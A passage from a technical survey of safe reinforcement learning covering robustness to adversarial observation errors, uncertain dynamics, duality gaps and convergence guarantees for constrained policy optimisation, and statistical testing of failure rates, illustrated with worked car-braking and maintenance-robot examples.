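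$$J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi\circ\nu)\le\frac{2\max|r|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{TV}\big].$$

If rewards lie between −1 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and errors move 5% of the action probability on average, the bound is 1,000, although two returns can't differ by more than 200. Andam and colleagues make the constraint usable by estimating the largest reward from recent runs, rescaling the gradient and leaving out a term for the change between successive policies, so a policy that satisfies the resulting constraint has no guarantee.

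The adjustable weight often helped. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, the fixed penalty gave a return of 6,129 without attack and 401 under the strongest attack. With the adjustable weight, the returns were 5,763 and 3,866. On Hopper, a hopping robot, the adjustable weight did not help.

All of these figures measure return. The derivation would also work for a safety cost, since it requires only that the quantity be bounded at each step, but Andam and colleagues applied it only to reward. Liu and colleagues tested a smoothness penalty on safety, using the observations that changed the action probabilities most. Under the cost-maximiser, the penalty reduced the cost on Car-Run from 184 to 14 but left it at 71 on Ant-Run. A policy that reacts smoothly on average can still exceed the speed limit if the robot already moves close to it.

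### Certified bounds

A certificate is a proven limit that holds for every error within the bounds, so it doesn't depend on how well an adversary searches. One approach adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before the policy sees it. An adversary who shifts an observation by $\epsilon$ then only shifts the centre of the noise. The shifted and unshifted noise overlap, and the total variation between them is

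$$D_{TV}=2\Phi\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\Big)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A shift as large as $\sigma$ gives 38%, and one four times as large gives 95%. The probability of any event in the run can change by at most this amount. If 1% of normal runs contain a violation and the adversary shifts one observation by $\sigma$, at most 39% of runs will contain one. The certificate is valid but weak, and more noise would strengthen it at the expense of the policy's performance.

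In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) use this overlap to certify a lower bound on reward. They measure reward by the exponential utility $\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]$ with $\beta < 0$, which is roughly the average return minus a penalty for its variance. They find the lowest utility over all distributions of runs within the permitted distance by solving a convex problem whose dual has only two variables. They estimate the answer from sampled runs, with a margin for sampling error at 99% confidence.

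The derivation assumes that the adversary alters only the first observation. Li and colleagues justify this by noting that an early error affects the whole run. But the derivation does not cover a sensor that reads 3 m too long at every step, which is the error that makes the car crash.

They also trained policies with different degrees of risk aversion. In a simulated lunar landing, the certified bound improved as $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7 but fell at −0.8. The reason is easier to see in a machine maintenance task, where a cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, so a small misreading of its condition rarely changes the decision. An overly cautious policy repairs it so early that the cost of maintenance outweighs this benefit.

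The table shows which of these results concern safety cost.

| Work | Quantity | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, bounds | safety cost | proven limit, often too loose to use |
| Liu and colleagues, training | safety cost | test results under particular attacks |
| Xu and colleagues | safety cost | learned estimate of the worst case |
| Andam and colleagues | reward | proven bound, approximated in training |
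| Li and colleagues | reward | certificate at 99% confidence, for an error in the first observation |

A certified lower bound on reward doesn't limit a separate safety cost. In Car-Run, reward rose even as the robot broke its speed limit at nearly every step.

### Training against the worst dynamics

When the dynamics are uncertain, the adversary chooses how the environment responds. The *robust value* of a state is its expected future cost under the worst dynamics in the uncertainty set. If the adversary can choose separately for every state and action, this value satisfies

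$$V_C^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big(c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_C^\pi(s')\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contains the possible distributions over next states after action $a$ in state $s$. The maximising distributions together form the *worst-case transition* for the policy. Choosing a distribution separately for each state and action is pessimistic, because it allows the road to be wet at one distance from the obstacle and dry at the next.

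Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that two earlier methods trained a critic on this equation and inserted its predictions into the ordinary policy gradient without accounting for how the worst-case transition depends on the policy. The ordinary gradient weights each state by how often the policy visits it in the training simulator, but the worst-case transition can lead to quite different states.

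A simple example shows that this can reverse the gradient. Suppose a single parameter $x$ is the probability that the car brakes early, on any surface. On a dry road, early braking has an expected cost of 0.05, because the car behind may run into it, and late braking costs nothing. On ice, late braking costs 1 and early braking costs nothing. The simulator has ice on 1% of runs, and the uncertainty set allows any share $p$ from 1% to 10%. The expected cost is

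$$(1-p)\times 0.05x+p\,(1-x).$$

At $x = 0.5$, the worst case is $p = 10\%$. Raising $x$ changes the cost at a rate of $0.9 \times 0.05 - 0.1 = -0.055$, so the car should brake early more often. With the simulator's state weights, the rate is $0.99 \times 0.05 - 0.01 = +0.04$. Using robust values doesn't correct this, because the costs on each surface are already certain. Training would lower $x$ to zero and raise the worst-case cost from 0.073 to 0.1, whereas the best policy would lower it to 0.048.

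That best policy has $x \approx 0.95$. Above this point, the cost is lower on ice than on a dry road, so the worst case switches to $p = 1\%$ and the slope jumps from −0.055 to +0.04. The robust value has no derivative at the switch. Elsewhere, its gradient is the ordinary policy gradient in the worst-case environment, computed from that environment's values and state visits. For the car, the trainer can simulate several braking strengths between 2.5 and 5 m/s², find the one with the highest cost, and estimate the cost gradient from runs at that strength.

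Reward and cost can also have different worst cases. The car's reward penalises deceleration, so full braking from 10 m/s earns less on a dry road than on a wet one if the car has room to stop, but a crash is more likely on the wet road. Without uncertainty, a trainer can combine reward and cost into one signal, $r - \lambda c$, and train one critic on it. With uncertain dynamics, Wang and colleagues calculate two robust values, each with its own worst-case transition, and add their gradients. They also cap the multiplier $\lambda$ and pull it slightly towards zero at each update to stabilise training. Uncertain dynamics may create a duality gap, which the next section covers along with RRPO, a method that doesn't use a multiplier.

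Wang and colleagues work out one uncertainty set in detail, in which the adversary chooses the next state with a small probability $\delta$ and the next state otherwise comes from the simulator. The worst expected value of the next state is then $(1-\delta)$ times the simulator's average plus $\delta$ times the highest value of any state. This formula lets a trainer learn robust values from ordinary simulator runs, although the maximum is not differentiable everywhere and needs smoothing. The set has the same drawback as the total variation set described earlier, since the adversary can put the car directly into the obstacle.

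### Weak searches and excessive bounds

The cost an adversary finds is a lower bound on the worst case, so a low cost may only mean that the search was poor. A gradient search can miss errors where the gradient is zero. The car from the earlier example brakes fully below a measured distance of 11 m, so at 10.5 m a tiny change in the reading doesn't affect the braking. The gradient there is zero and the search finds no weakness, even though an overestimate of 0.6 m would release the brakes. Starting the search from several random points can find such errors.

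Andam and colleagues show that a policy's measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of attack. They tested each method on each robot against 2,328 attackers, drawn from three families with different settings. One policy for a simulated running robot had a return of 5,666 without attack, which fell to 401, 51 and −89 under the three families. Another policy for the same robot kept returns above 4,500 under two families and 3,728 under the third. No single family was the strongest against every policy, so a policy's success against one type of attack is weak evidence that it will withstand the others. The same problem affects searches for adversarial prompts in language models, discussed later.

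Bounds that are too wide make the policy too cautious. If the car's distance sensor can be wrong by up to $E$ metres, a policy that relies only on the latest reading must start braking at a measured $10 + E$ metres. It then stops $E$ metres short when the sensor is accurate. With $E = 20$, it cannot reliably park beside a charging point 5 m from a wall. Averaging several readings would help if the errors were independent, but it would not remove a persistent error.

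In Liu and colleagues' experiments, some training runs failed completely. On Drone-Run, combining a smoothness penalty with the reward-maximising adversary produced a policy with no violations but a reward of 0.3, compared with 346 for ordinary training. They explain that the penalty forced the policy to treat observations associated with high reward like those associated with lower reward, which discouraged any reward-seeking behaviour. A stricter target doesn't always improve robustness. When Andam and colleagues tightened the permitted loss of return from 20% to 10% for one method, its return under attack on the running robot fell from 4,680 to 888.

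Searching for the worst case also takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 200 gradient steps for each observation and report that a search takes less than 10 ms. At 10 ms each, the searches for a batch of 40,000 observations would take almost seven minutes of processor time. Training one policy took between four hours and seven days on four processors. Testing can take even more computation. Andam and colleagues' methods trained in about three hours or less, but running all the attackers against one method on one robot took about 1,382 processor-hours.

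## What the convergence proofs guarantee and where they stop

When an adversary finds no failure, its search may have been too weak. A convergence proof's guarantee covers every problem that meets its assumptions, including untested ones. But many proofs concern a different policy from the one a practitioner deploys, and neural networks often don't meet the assumptions.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

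A *stationary point* is a policy that no small change to the parameters improves, to first order. Such a policy can still be bad. For example, if the cost records only whether the car crashes, its gradient can be zero even when the car always crashes, so a method that minimised this cost could stop at a policy that always crashes.

The *global optimum* is the policy with the highest reward among all those that meet the constraint. Proving convergence to it takes stronger assumptions.

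Either claim can concern an *average* over the policies from training or the *last policy*. Suppose training alternates between a policy with an expected cost of 15 and one with an expected cost of 35, and the limit is 25. Choosing between the two with a fair coin toss before each run gives an expected cost of 25, which meets the limit. But the last policy may have an expected cost of 35, however long training continues.

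Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that guarantees typically hold for a mixture of policies. Deploying a mixture takes a lot of memory and computation, so practitioners deploy a single policy that those guarantees don't cover.

*Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives an early convergence result for nonlinear policies such as neural networks. Its method replaces the reward and cost near the current policy with convex quadratic functions built from policy gradient estimates, solves this easier problem, moves to its solution and repeats. The solutions converge to a stationary point of the original problem, but that point may be far from the best policy.

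### Why pricing violations can work

Lagrangian methods replace a limit with a weighted penalty on violations. For any weight, the best value of the penalized problem is at least the best value of the constrained one. The smallest difference between the two over all weights is the *duality gap*, which is zero if they are equal at some weight. Convex problems normally have no gap, but a CMDP is not convex in the policy.

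A two-state problem from Ma and colleagues' work on robust constraints shows why this turns out not to matter. We can think of it as a robot that is either working or in maintenance. Each step at work earns a reward of 1. While working, the robot requests maintenance with probability $x$, and half of the requests succeed. After one step in maintenance it returns to work. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the discounted numbers of steps at work and in maintenance are

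$$W = \frac{8}{4+x}, \qquad M = \frac{2x}{4+x}.$$

The constraint is a required minimum, $M \ge 0.1$, but the reasoning is the same as for a limit on cost.

| Policy | Work | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Never request ($x=0$) | 2 | 0 |
| Always request ($x=1$) | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Toss a coin before each run and follow one of these | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Request half the time ($x=0.5$) | 1.778 | 0.222 |
| Request with probability $4/9$ | 1.8 | 0.2 |

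Averaging the action probabilities of the two extreme policies gives $x = 0.5$, which earns less than the average of their rewards. The return is therefore not concave in the policy. But the policy with $x = 4/9$ has exactly the same visits as the coin toss. In general, if $d(s,a)$ is how often a mixture visits each state and takes each action, the single policy

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d(s,a')}$$

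reproduces those visits. Any average of two policies' visit frequencies therefore belongs to some policy, so the visit frequencies form a convex set. Reward and cost are linear in these frequencies, so the achievable pairs of reward and cost also form a convex set. At the constrained optimum, a straight line touches the edge of this set without cutting through it, and the slope of that line is the right multiplier.

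For the robot, $W + M = 2$ for every policy, so the optimal multiplier is 1. The Lagrangian is then $W + (M - 0.1) = 1.9$. The best policy that meets the constraint has $x \approx 0.21$, and its reward is also 1.9, so there is no duality gap.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the duality gap is zero for a general class of policies and approximately zero for sufficiently flexible parametrisations. The result requires that some policy meet the constraint with a margin. They warn that a zero gap doesn't make every problem solvable, because the trainer still has to find the best policy for each value of the Lagrange multiplier.

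*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes more optimistically that constrained training is no harder than ordinary training, apart from finding the multipliers, which is relatively simple. The robot example shows a difficulty that remains even once the multiplier is found. At a multiplier of 1, every policy has the same Lagrangian value. Slightly below 1, the best policy never requests maintenance, and slightly above 1, it always does. The correct multiplier therefore doesn't determine the correct policy, and a multiplier that hovers around 1 makes the robot switch between the two extremes. A mixture that always requests maintenance in a quarter of runs and never requests it in the others is optimal, although neither policy is optimal on its own.

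### Making the last policy converge

One remedy is to make the best policy unique at each multiplier. Suppose the robot also receives a bonus of 0.01 times the *entropy* of its choice, a measure of how random the choice is. At a multiplier of 0.97, the single best policy is then the one with $x \approx 0.21$, and the best policy shifts gradually as the multiplier changes.

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, use an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic term that pulls the multiplier towards zero. They update the policy and the multiplier at the same time and prove a convergence rate for the policies themselves, not just their average. However, the pull leaves the constraint slightly unmet. If its strength is 0.01 per unit of the multiplier, the multiplier stops changing only when the robot is about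 0.01 short of its required 0.1. A weaker pull reduces this shortfall but stabilises training less.

Their second method uses *optimistic* gradients, which extrapolate from the latest two gradients. In its simplest form, the method changes the multiplier by $\alpha(2e_k - e_{k-1})$ at each update, where $e_k$ is the current excess cost. These changes add up to the usual accumulated-excess term plus $\alpha e_k$, the proportional term of a PID multiplier.

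Lu and colleagues instead use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty as ALaM does. Their proof covers tabular policies and log-linear policies, whose action scores are linear in fixed features. They note that earlier guarantees for the last policy were largely limited to tabular settings or to algorithms that people rarely use. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) extends such guarantees to an agent that has to explore while it learns. On a synthetic problem, its regularised method was stable, while the unregularised version oscillated more. Both extensions rely on special structure in the problem or the policy, which a deep network may lack.

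### How fast the error shrinks

Several proofs of global convergence use the *natural gradient*, which rescales the policy gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. If the policy is a table with one score for each state and action, a natural gradient step adds a multiple of $Q(s,a)$ to each score, even in states the policy rarely visits. This avoids the small weight that the ordinary gradient gives to those states, but only if the critic is accurate there too.

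Xu, Liang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, analyse natural-gradient steps that alternate between raising reward and lowering cost. For a table with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, they prove that after $T$ updates both the loss of reward and the excess cost are at most a constant times

$$\frac{\sqrt{|S||A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt{T}}.$$

With 100 states, 10 actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is about $31{,}600/\sqrt{T}$, ignoring the constant factor. It falls to 1 after about a billion updates. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 100. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

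The guarantee applies to a policy chosen at random from those whose estimated cost exceeded the limit by at most a small tolerance, not to the last policy. If the cost estimates are accurate, the bound on cost holds for every one of these policies, but the bound on reward holds only on average over the random choice. The proof shows that either there are enough of these policies for their average reward to be close to the optimum, or their average reward is at least the optimum.

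In 2020, Ding and colleagues proved global convergence for a natural-gradient method with a Lagrange multiplier. Xu and colleagues report that, with function approximation, the method's reward error shrinks as fast as CRPO's but its constraint violation shrinks more slowly.

| How the error shrinks | Where this applies | Increase needed for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt{T}$ | CRPO, reward and cost | 100 times as many updates |
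| $1/T^{1/4}$ | violation with the 2020 multiplier method | 10,000 times as many updates |
| $1/m^{1/8}$ | extra error when CRPO uses a two-layer network of width $m$ | a network 100 million times as wide |

For example, suppose a policy exceeds its cost limit by 0.1 after 1,000 updates and the excess shrinks at the same rate as the bound. Reducing the excess to 0.01 takes 100,000 updates in total at the first rate and 10 million at the second. CRPO's critic also needs roughly $T$ training steps per policy update, so 100 times as many updates require about 10,000 times as many critic steps.

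The error in the last row of the table matters most for neural policies, because more training does not reduce it. Halving it requires a network 256 times as wide. The theorem also assumes a particular network in which only the first layer is trained.

Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two simulated tasks, one balancing and one swinging, each with two constraints. Under CRPO, the constrained quantities stayed close to their limits. A method with multipliers also ended within the limits, but during training it often enforced them too strongly or too weakly, even with a well-tuned step size. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 units, so the theorem does not cover these results.

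### Convergence under limits on tail risk

The argument from visit frequencies requires cost to be an average. CVaR and other tail measures are not linear in the visit frequencies, because they depend on how costs add up within a run. *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) reports that earlier methods for CVaR limits guaranteed only local convergence, and gives a method that reaches the global optimum in the tabular setting. The method covers *spectral risk measures*, which include CVaR and average the costs of all runs, giving more weight to the worse ones.

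The method, SRCPO, splits the problem into an inner and an outer problem. For CVaR, the inner problem fixes the threshold $\eta$ from the formula given earlier, so the constraint limits the average of $\max(0, C-\eta)$. This is easier to handle, provided the policy can observe the cost already incurred in the run. The outer problem searches for the best threshold. It may not be convex, so following a gradient could lead to a suboptimal threshold. SRCPO therefore learns a probability distribution over candidate thresholds and shifts probability towards those whose policies earn the most reward within the limit. For other spectral measures, it approximates the weights with a step function, and the error is inversely proportional to the number of steps.

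SRCPO's proof assumes that some policy meets the limit, that the states (including the accumulated cost) form a finite table, and that the set of candidate thresholds is finite. In the experiments, SRCPO had the highest reward among the methods that met their CVaR limits in every task. But to keep the comparison fair, its networks did not observe the accumulated cost, an input the proof depends on.

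### Assumptions that neural policies need not meet

Zhang and colleagues prove that in ALaM, which uses a separate multiplier for each state, the multipliers converge and any limit of the policy sequence is globally optimal. They assume that every policy update solves its optimization problem exactly, that the multiplier network fits every target, that the return is concave in the policy, and that the risk from every state is convex in the policy. They would have preferred to derive convexity from visit frequencies, but could not easily extend that argument to infinitely many states, each with its own constraint.

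The robot violates the assumption about return, since requesting maintenance half the time earns 1.778, less than the 1.8 from averaging the two extremes. The car violates the assumption about risk. ALaM's experiments use a yes-or-no cost at each step, so the risk is the discounted cost of the steps after the car passes the obstacle. If only the first such step counts and $\gamma = 0.95$, a car starting at 12 m/s has a risk of about 0.4 when it brakes at 4 m/s² and zero at 5 m/s². If the risk were convex, it would be at most 0.2 at 4.5 m/s², but it is above 0.35. Counting the later steps doesn't remove the problem, because the proof requires the risk to be continuous, and it still jumps to zero once the car brakes hard enough to stop in time.

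In *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024) make an even stronger assumption, that the Lagrangian, which combines the objective with the weighted constraints, is strongly convex in the policy's parameters. They acknowledge that this generally fails in reinforcement learning, but say they chose it to simplify the exposition. A weaker version would assume convexity only near a local minimum, which would limit the conclusion to that neighbourhood.

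Hao and colleagues prove, without assuming convexity, that with exact gradients and small enough steps, CCPO brings the risk close to its minimum in a bounded number of updates and keeps it there. At some later update, it reaches an approximately stationary point within this low-risk region. The proof doesn't guarantee that the reward is the highest possible or that the final policy is stationary. The minimum risk may be above zero, and because the risk is averaged over starting states, a rare start can remain dangerous.

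The most demanding condition is *gradient domination*:

$$\|g_{\text{risk}}(\theta)\| \ge c\,\big(\mathcal{R}(\theta) - \mathcal{R}^\star\big),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the risk, $\mathcal{R}^\star$ is its minimum and $c$ is a positive constant. The gradient may become small only when the risk is close to its minimum. Suppose a single parameter sets the probability $p$ that a car brakes, through a logistic function, and the car crashes with probability $1-p$. The gradient then has size $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.0001$, the car almost always crashes but the gradient is only 0.0001, so $c$ can be at most 0.0001.

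For tabular policies with bounded parameters, Hao and colleagues cite a result that gives such a constant, but the example shows that the constant can be tiny. A neural network may have stationary points with high risk, where no $c$ satisfies the condition. Even where the condition holds, the bound on the number of updates is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the permitted excess risk when that risk is small, so making it ten times smaller raises the bound 10,000-fold. The bound grows this fast because a smaller permitted excess risk also requires smaller steps and thresholds.

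### How uncertain dynamics open a gap

Everything above assumes a single set of dynamics. Ma and colleagues showed that a duality gap can appear when the constraint must hold over a range of them. In their two-state problem, suppose that the success rate of a maintenance request can be anything from 25% to 75%. The worst case for reward is 75%, because the robot then spends the most time away from work. The worst case for maintenance is 25%. The worst-case values are

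$$W = \frac{4}{2+0.75x}, \qquad M = \frac{2x}{8+x}.$$

To guarantee $M \ge 0.1$, the robot must request maintenance at least 42% of the time. The table's last column shows the Lagrangian $W + \lambda(M - 0.1)$ at the best multiplier, $\lambda = 2.45$.

| Policy | Worst-case work | Worst-case maintenance | Priced value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never request | 2 | 0 | 1.755 |
| Request 42% of the time | 1.727 | 0.1 | 1.727 |
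| Always request | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |

The best reward under the constraint is 1.727, but the Lagrangian relaxation reaches 1.755, so the gap is 0.027. (Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22, but they require $M \ge 1$, which no policy can meet because the worst-case $M$ is at most 0.222.) Although the gap is small, it is a serious problem for training because no multiplier makes the correct policy the best one. Below a certain multiplier, the best policy never requests maintenance, and above it, the best policy always does.

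The extra reward comes from mixing two policies. If the robot always requests maintenance in 45% of runs and never does in the other 55%, its worst-case values are 1.755 and 0.1. With known dynamics, a single policy could reproduce this mixture's visits. Here no single policy can, because matching the mixture's maintenance time at a 25% success rate takes a request probability of 42%, while matching its working time at a 75% success rate takes 37%.

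Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues removed the gap in 2024 by allowing this kind of mixture. As Ma and colleagues describe it, the method picks a deterministic policy at random at the start of each round. Whether that is acceptable depends on the requirement. In the example, the robot would get no maintenance in more than half its runs.

A gap removes the usual argument for why methods with multipliers should work, though, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that every such method must fail.

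### Training without a multiplier

Ma and colleagues' own method, *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* or RRPO, adapts CRPO to uncertain dynamics. It keeps a record of the best reward so far among policies that met the constraints, and treats that reward as one more requirement. Each iteration estimates the worst-case reward and constraint values and then does one of three things:

- If a constraint fails by more than a tolerance, it takes a step to repair that constraint.
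- If the constraints hold but the reward has fallen below the record by more than the tolerance, it takes a step to raise the reward.
- If everything is within tolerance, it saves the policy and updates the record.

As printed, the algorithm saves an acceptable policy without updating it, so with exact estimates it would stay at the first acceptable policy forever. A working version also has to take a reward step when it saves a policy, as CRPO does.

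RRPO's errors in reward and constraints shrink as $1/\sqrt{T}$, down to a remainder proportional to the width of the uncertainty set. Ma and colleagues added this remainder after a public review exposed an error in an earlier version of the proof. They measure the width by the total variation distance between next-state distributions. It is 0.5 for the robot and 1, the largest possible value, for the car, because even slightly different braking strengths lead to different next states. The guarantee is therefore weak for the car, however similar the roads are. The proof also assumes that the worst-case critics are accurate and that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency, which random starting states can ensure.

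In a grid-world test, an agent had to reach a target on a 4-by-6 grid without hitting certain blocks or leaving the grid. The agent moved reliably in training but could slip in testing. CRPO learned the shortest path, which risks violations when the agent slips, while RRPO learned a longer, safer one. In the mountain-car test, a car had to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit, and gravity rose from 0.0025 to 0.003 in the worst case. Both methods reached the goal under normal gravity, but RRPO had a much lower constraint cost under the stronger gravity.

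These tests compare RRPO with a method that ignores uncertainty, so they don't show whether avoiding multipliers helped. A more relevant third test used a simulated running robot with an energy limit. RRPO earned more reward within the limit than a robust method with multipliers. The results of a robust version of CRPO varied much more than RRPO's, partly because robust CRPO outputs a randomly chosen policy.

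The *epigraph* method, which Kitamura and colleagues published in 2025, also avoids multipliers. It sets a reward target and checks whether any policy can reach it while meeting the constraints, by minimising the largest shortfall from the target or any constraint. It repeats this check in a binary search for the highest achievable target. For the robot, a target of 1.7 is achievable because requesting maintenance 45% of the time meets both requirements. A target of 1.75 is not, because reaching it means requesting maintenance at most 38% of the time, and the constraint requires at least 42%. Repeatedly halving the interval leads to 1.727, the correct value.

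According to Ma and colleagues, the epigraph method converges to the exact optimum, but the number of updates it needs for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. RRPO needs only $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates but may never remove its remaining error. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many updates with the epigraph method and 100 times as many with RRPO.

### Signs of stalled training

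The proofs rarely cover the policy in use, so a practitioner has to judge from the training curves whether training has converged. An oscillating multiplier is the easiest problem to recognise. If the swings don't shrink, as in the earlier example, saving policies throughout training and choosing one by its results is safer than taking the last. The chosen policy then needs a fresh set of test runs, because it may have had the lowest measured cost by chance.

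A small entropy bonus can help show why a policy keeps switching between extremes. With known dynamics, a bonus of 0.01 makes the robot's best policy change gradually with the multiplier. With the uncertain success rate, the best policy still jumps from rarely requesting maintenance to almost always requesting it. If the jumps persist with a small bonus, a method without multipliers may work better than further tuning.

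Conflicting gradients are harder to interpret. Hao and colleagues measure the conflict by the cosine of the angle between the direction that raises reward fastest and the one that lowers risk fastest:

$$\chi = \frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{risk}}}{\|g_{\text{task}}\|\,\|g_{\text{risk}}\|}.$$

At $\chi = -1$ the directions are exactly opposite. CCPO's first-order improvements are proportional to $1-\chi^2$, so at $\chi = -0.99$ they are 2% of what they would be for perpendicular gradients of the same length. But with a limit on cost, the two gradients are also opposite at a constrained optimum where the limit restricts the policy, so a value near $-1$ with the cost at its limit may mean that training has finished. If the cost is above its limit, a value near $-1$ means that the policy can't become safer without losing reward, and a method that has to improve both will stall. Noisy gradient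 estimates can push $\chi$ towards zero and hide the conflict, so the measurement needs a large batch.

A policy can also get stuck above its cost limit. Besides an impossible limit or a critic that misses unsafe actions, the cause can be the policy's learning rate. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues trained a simulated car with a cost limit of 10 and a fixed multiplier. At a multiplier of 1, a learning rate of 0.0006 worked better, and the policy trained at 0.0003 stayed above the limit. At a multiplier of 5, the lower rate worked better. A larger multiplier makes the priced objective steeper and more curved, so their analysis sets the learning rate to

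$$\frac{1}{2(L_R + \lambda L_C)},$$

where $L_R$ and $L_C$ bound how quickly the reward and cost gradients change. If the two are equal, raising the multiplier from 1 to 5 cuts the learning rate to a third. It is therefore worth trying several learning rates before concluding that the limit is impossible to meet.

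## Measuring how safe the trained policy is in states it has not seen

After training, someone has to decide from a limited number of test runs whether the policy is safe enough to use. The policy may later meet states and roads that no test included. What they can conclude from the tests depends on whether the safety requirement limits an average, a probability or a maximum.

### Why maxima are harder to test than averages

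Test runs can bound an average cost without any knowledge of how costs are distributed. If every run costs between 0 and $B$, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the true mean exceeds the mean of $n$ independent runs by at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

For a car whose impact speed is at most 12 m/s, this margin is 0.15 m/s after 10,000 runs and 0.015 m/s after a million.

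A maximum has no such bound. Suppose one policy never crashes and another crashes at 12 m/s in one run in a million. The second policy has a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 test runs without a crash, so its results usually look the same as the first policy's, even though their worst-case crash speeds are 0 and 12 m/s.

The worst result in a sample approaches the true worst case as the sample grows, but a tester can't know how fast without an assumption about the distribution. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a one-dimensional example, restated here for the car. Suppose a policy always stops in time but sometimes only just, so the smallest possible spare distance is zero. If the spare distance is spread evenly between 0 and 10 m, the smallest value is about 1 cm in 1,000 runs and about 0.01 mm in a million. If the probability of having less than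 $x$ metres to spare is instead $e^{-1/x}$, the smallest value is typically 14 cm after 1,000 runs and still 7 cm after a million.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

A limit on the probability of failure is easier to test. If a policy fails with probability $p$, then $n$ independent runs are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

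$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$. After 300 clean runs the bound is 1%, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million clean runs. With a real car and four-second runs, that is 139 days of continuous driving.

Simulation is much faster. *CRAX*, a benchmark that runs on graphics processors, reached about a million steps per second on two robot tasks (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026). At that speed, three million car runs of 40 steps would take two minutes, but the resulting bound would apply only to the simulated car.

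If $k$ of the $n$ runs fail, the bound is the value of $p$ at which the probability of $k$ or fewer failures is 5%. For ten failures in 1,000 runs, the bound is 1.7%.

These bounds assume that the tester chose the policy before drawing the test runs. Suppose 20 policies each fail in 0.3% of runs, and the tester looks for one that completes 1,000 runs without a failure. Each policy has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. A policy retrained to correct failures found in a test also needs fresh runs, because the original runs influenced its training.

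*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs needed to estimate a policy's failure rate by making dangerous conditions more common in the test, then weighting each run by its real probability divided by its probability in the test. Suppose fast starts make up 1% of real runs, and a policy crashes in 10% of fast starts and never otherwise. Its failure rate is 0.1%, and estimating that with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 ordinary runs. If half the test runs start fast, each crash counts as $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$ of a failure, and about 1,900 runs are enough.

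The tester has to know which conditions are dangerous. A test that used only fast starts would miss any crash that follows a slow start. The method also works poorly when the tester changes the probabilities at every step, because the corrections for each step are multiplied together. If a bad sensor reading has a 10% chance at each step and the tester doubles it, a 40-step run with no bad readings has a weight of 111, while one with only bad readings has a weight of about a trillionth. A few heavily weighted runs can then dominate the estimate.

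### Covering the states between the tests

Finding every state from which a policy fails is much harder than estimating how often it fails. The car's state consists of distance and speed, so a grid with ten values of each has 100 points. If the state had twenty numbers, a grid with ten values of each would have $10^{20}$ points, and testing them at a million runs per second would take about three million years. The $3/n$ bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but it doesn't identify where the failures are.

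A smoothness assumption lets each test cover nearby states. Under the policy that always brakes at 4 m/s², a car starting 15 m from the obstacle at speed $v$ has $15 - v^2/8$ m to spare when it stops. For speeds up to 12 m/s, this distance changes by at most 3 m for each m/s of speed. In a test at 10.5 m/s the car has 1.22 m to spare, which would take a speed increase of at least $1.22/3 = 0.41$ m/s to use up. The car must therefore also stop in time from every speed between 10.5 and 10.9 m/s. The true limit for stopping in time is 10.95 m/s.

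The assumed smoothness limit has to be correct, and passing tests doesn't show that it is. If the tester had assumed a change of at most 2 m for each m/s, the same test would seem to prove the car safe up to 11.1 m/s, but the car crashes from that speed. There may be no usable limit when a policy switches suddenly from coasting to full braking, or when a robot makes contact with objects.

Smoothness also doesn't stop the number of tests from growing. A policy with a small safety margin needs a finer grid, and halving the grid spacing in a twenty-dimensional state space multiplies the number of points by about a million. Formal verification, covered in the next section, can sometimes prove a property for a whole region without testing its points.

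### Probably approximately correct constrained learning

The bounds above apply to a finished policy. Learning theory considers what a trainer can guarantee from the training data alone. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, extended the standard theory to problems with constraints. They call a class of models learnable if, for any error $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, enough samples produce a model that meets these conditions with probability at least $1-\delta$:

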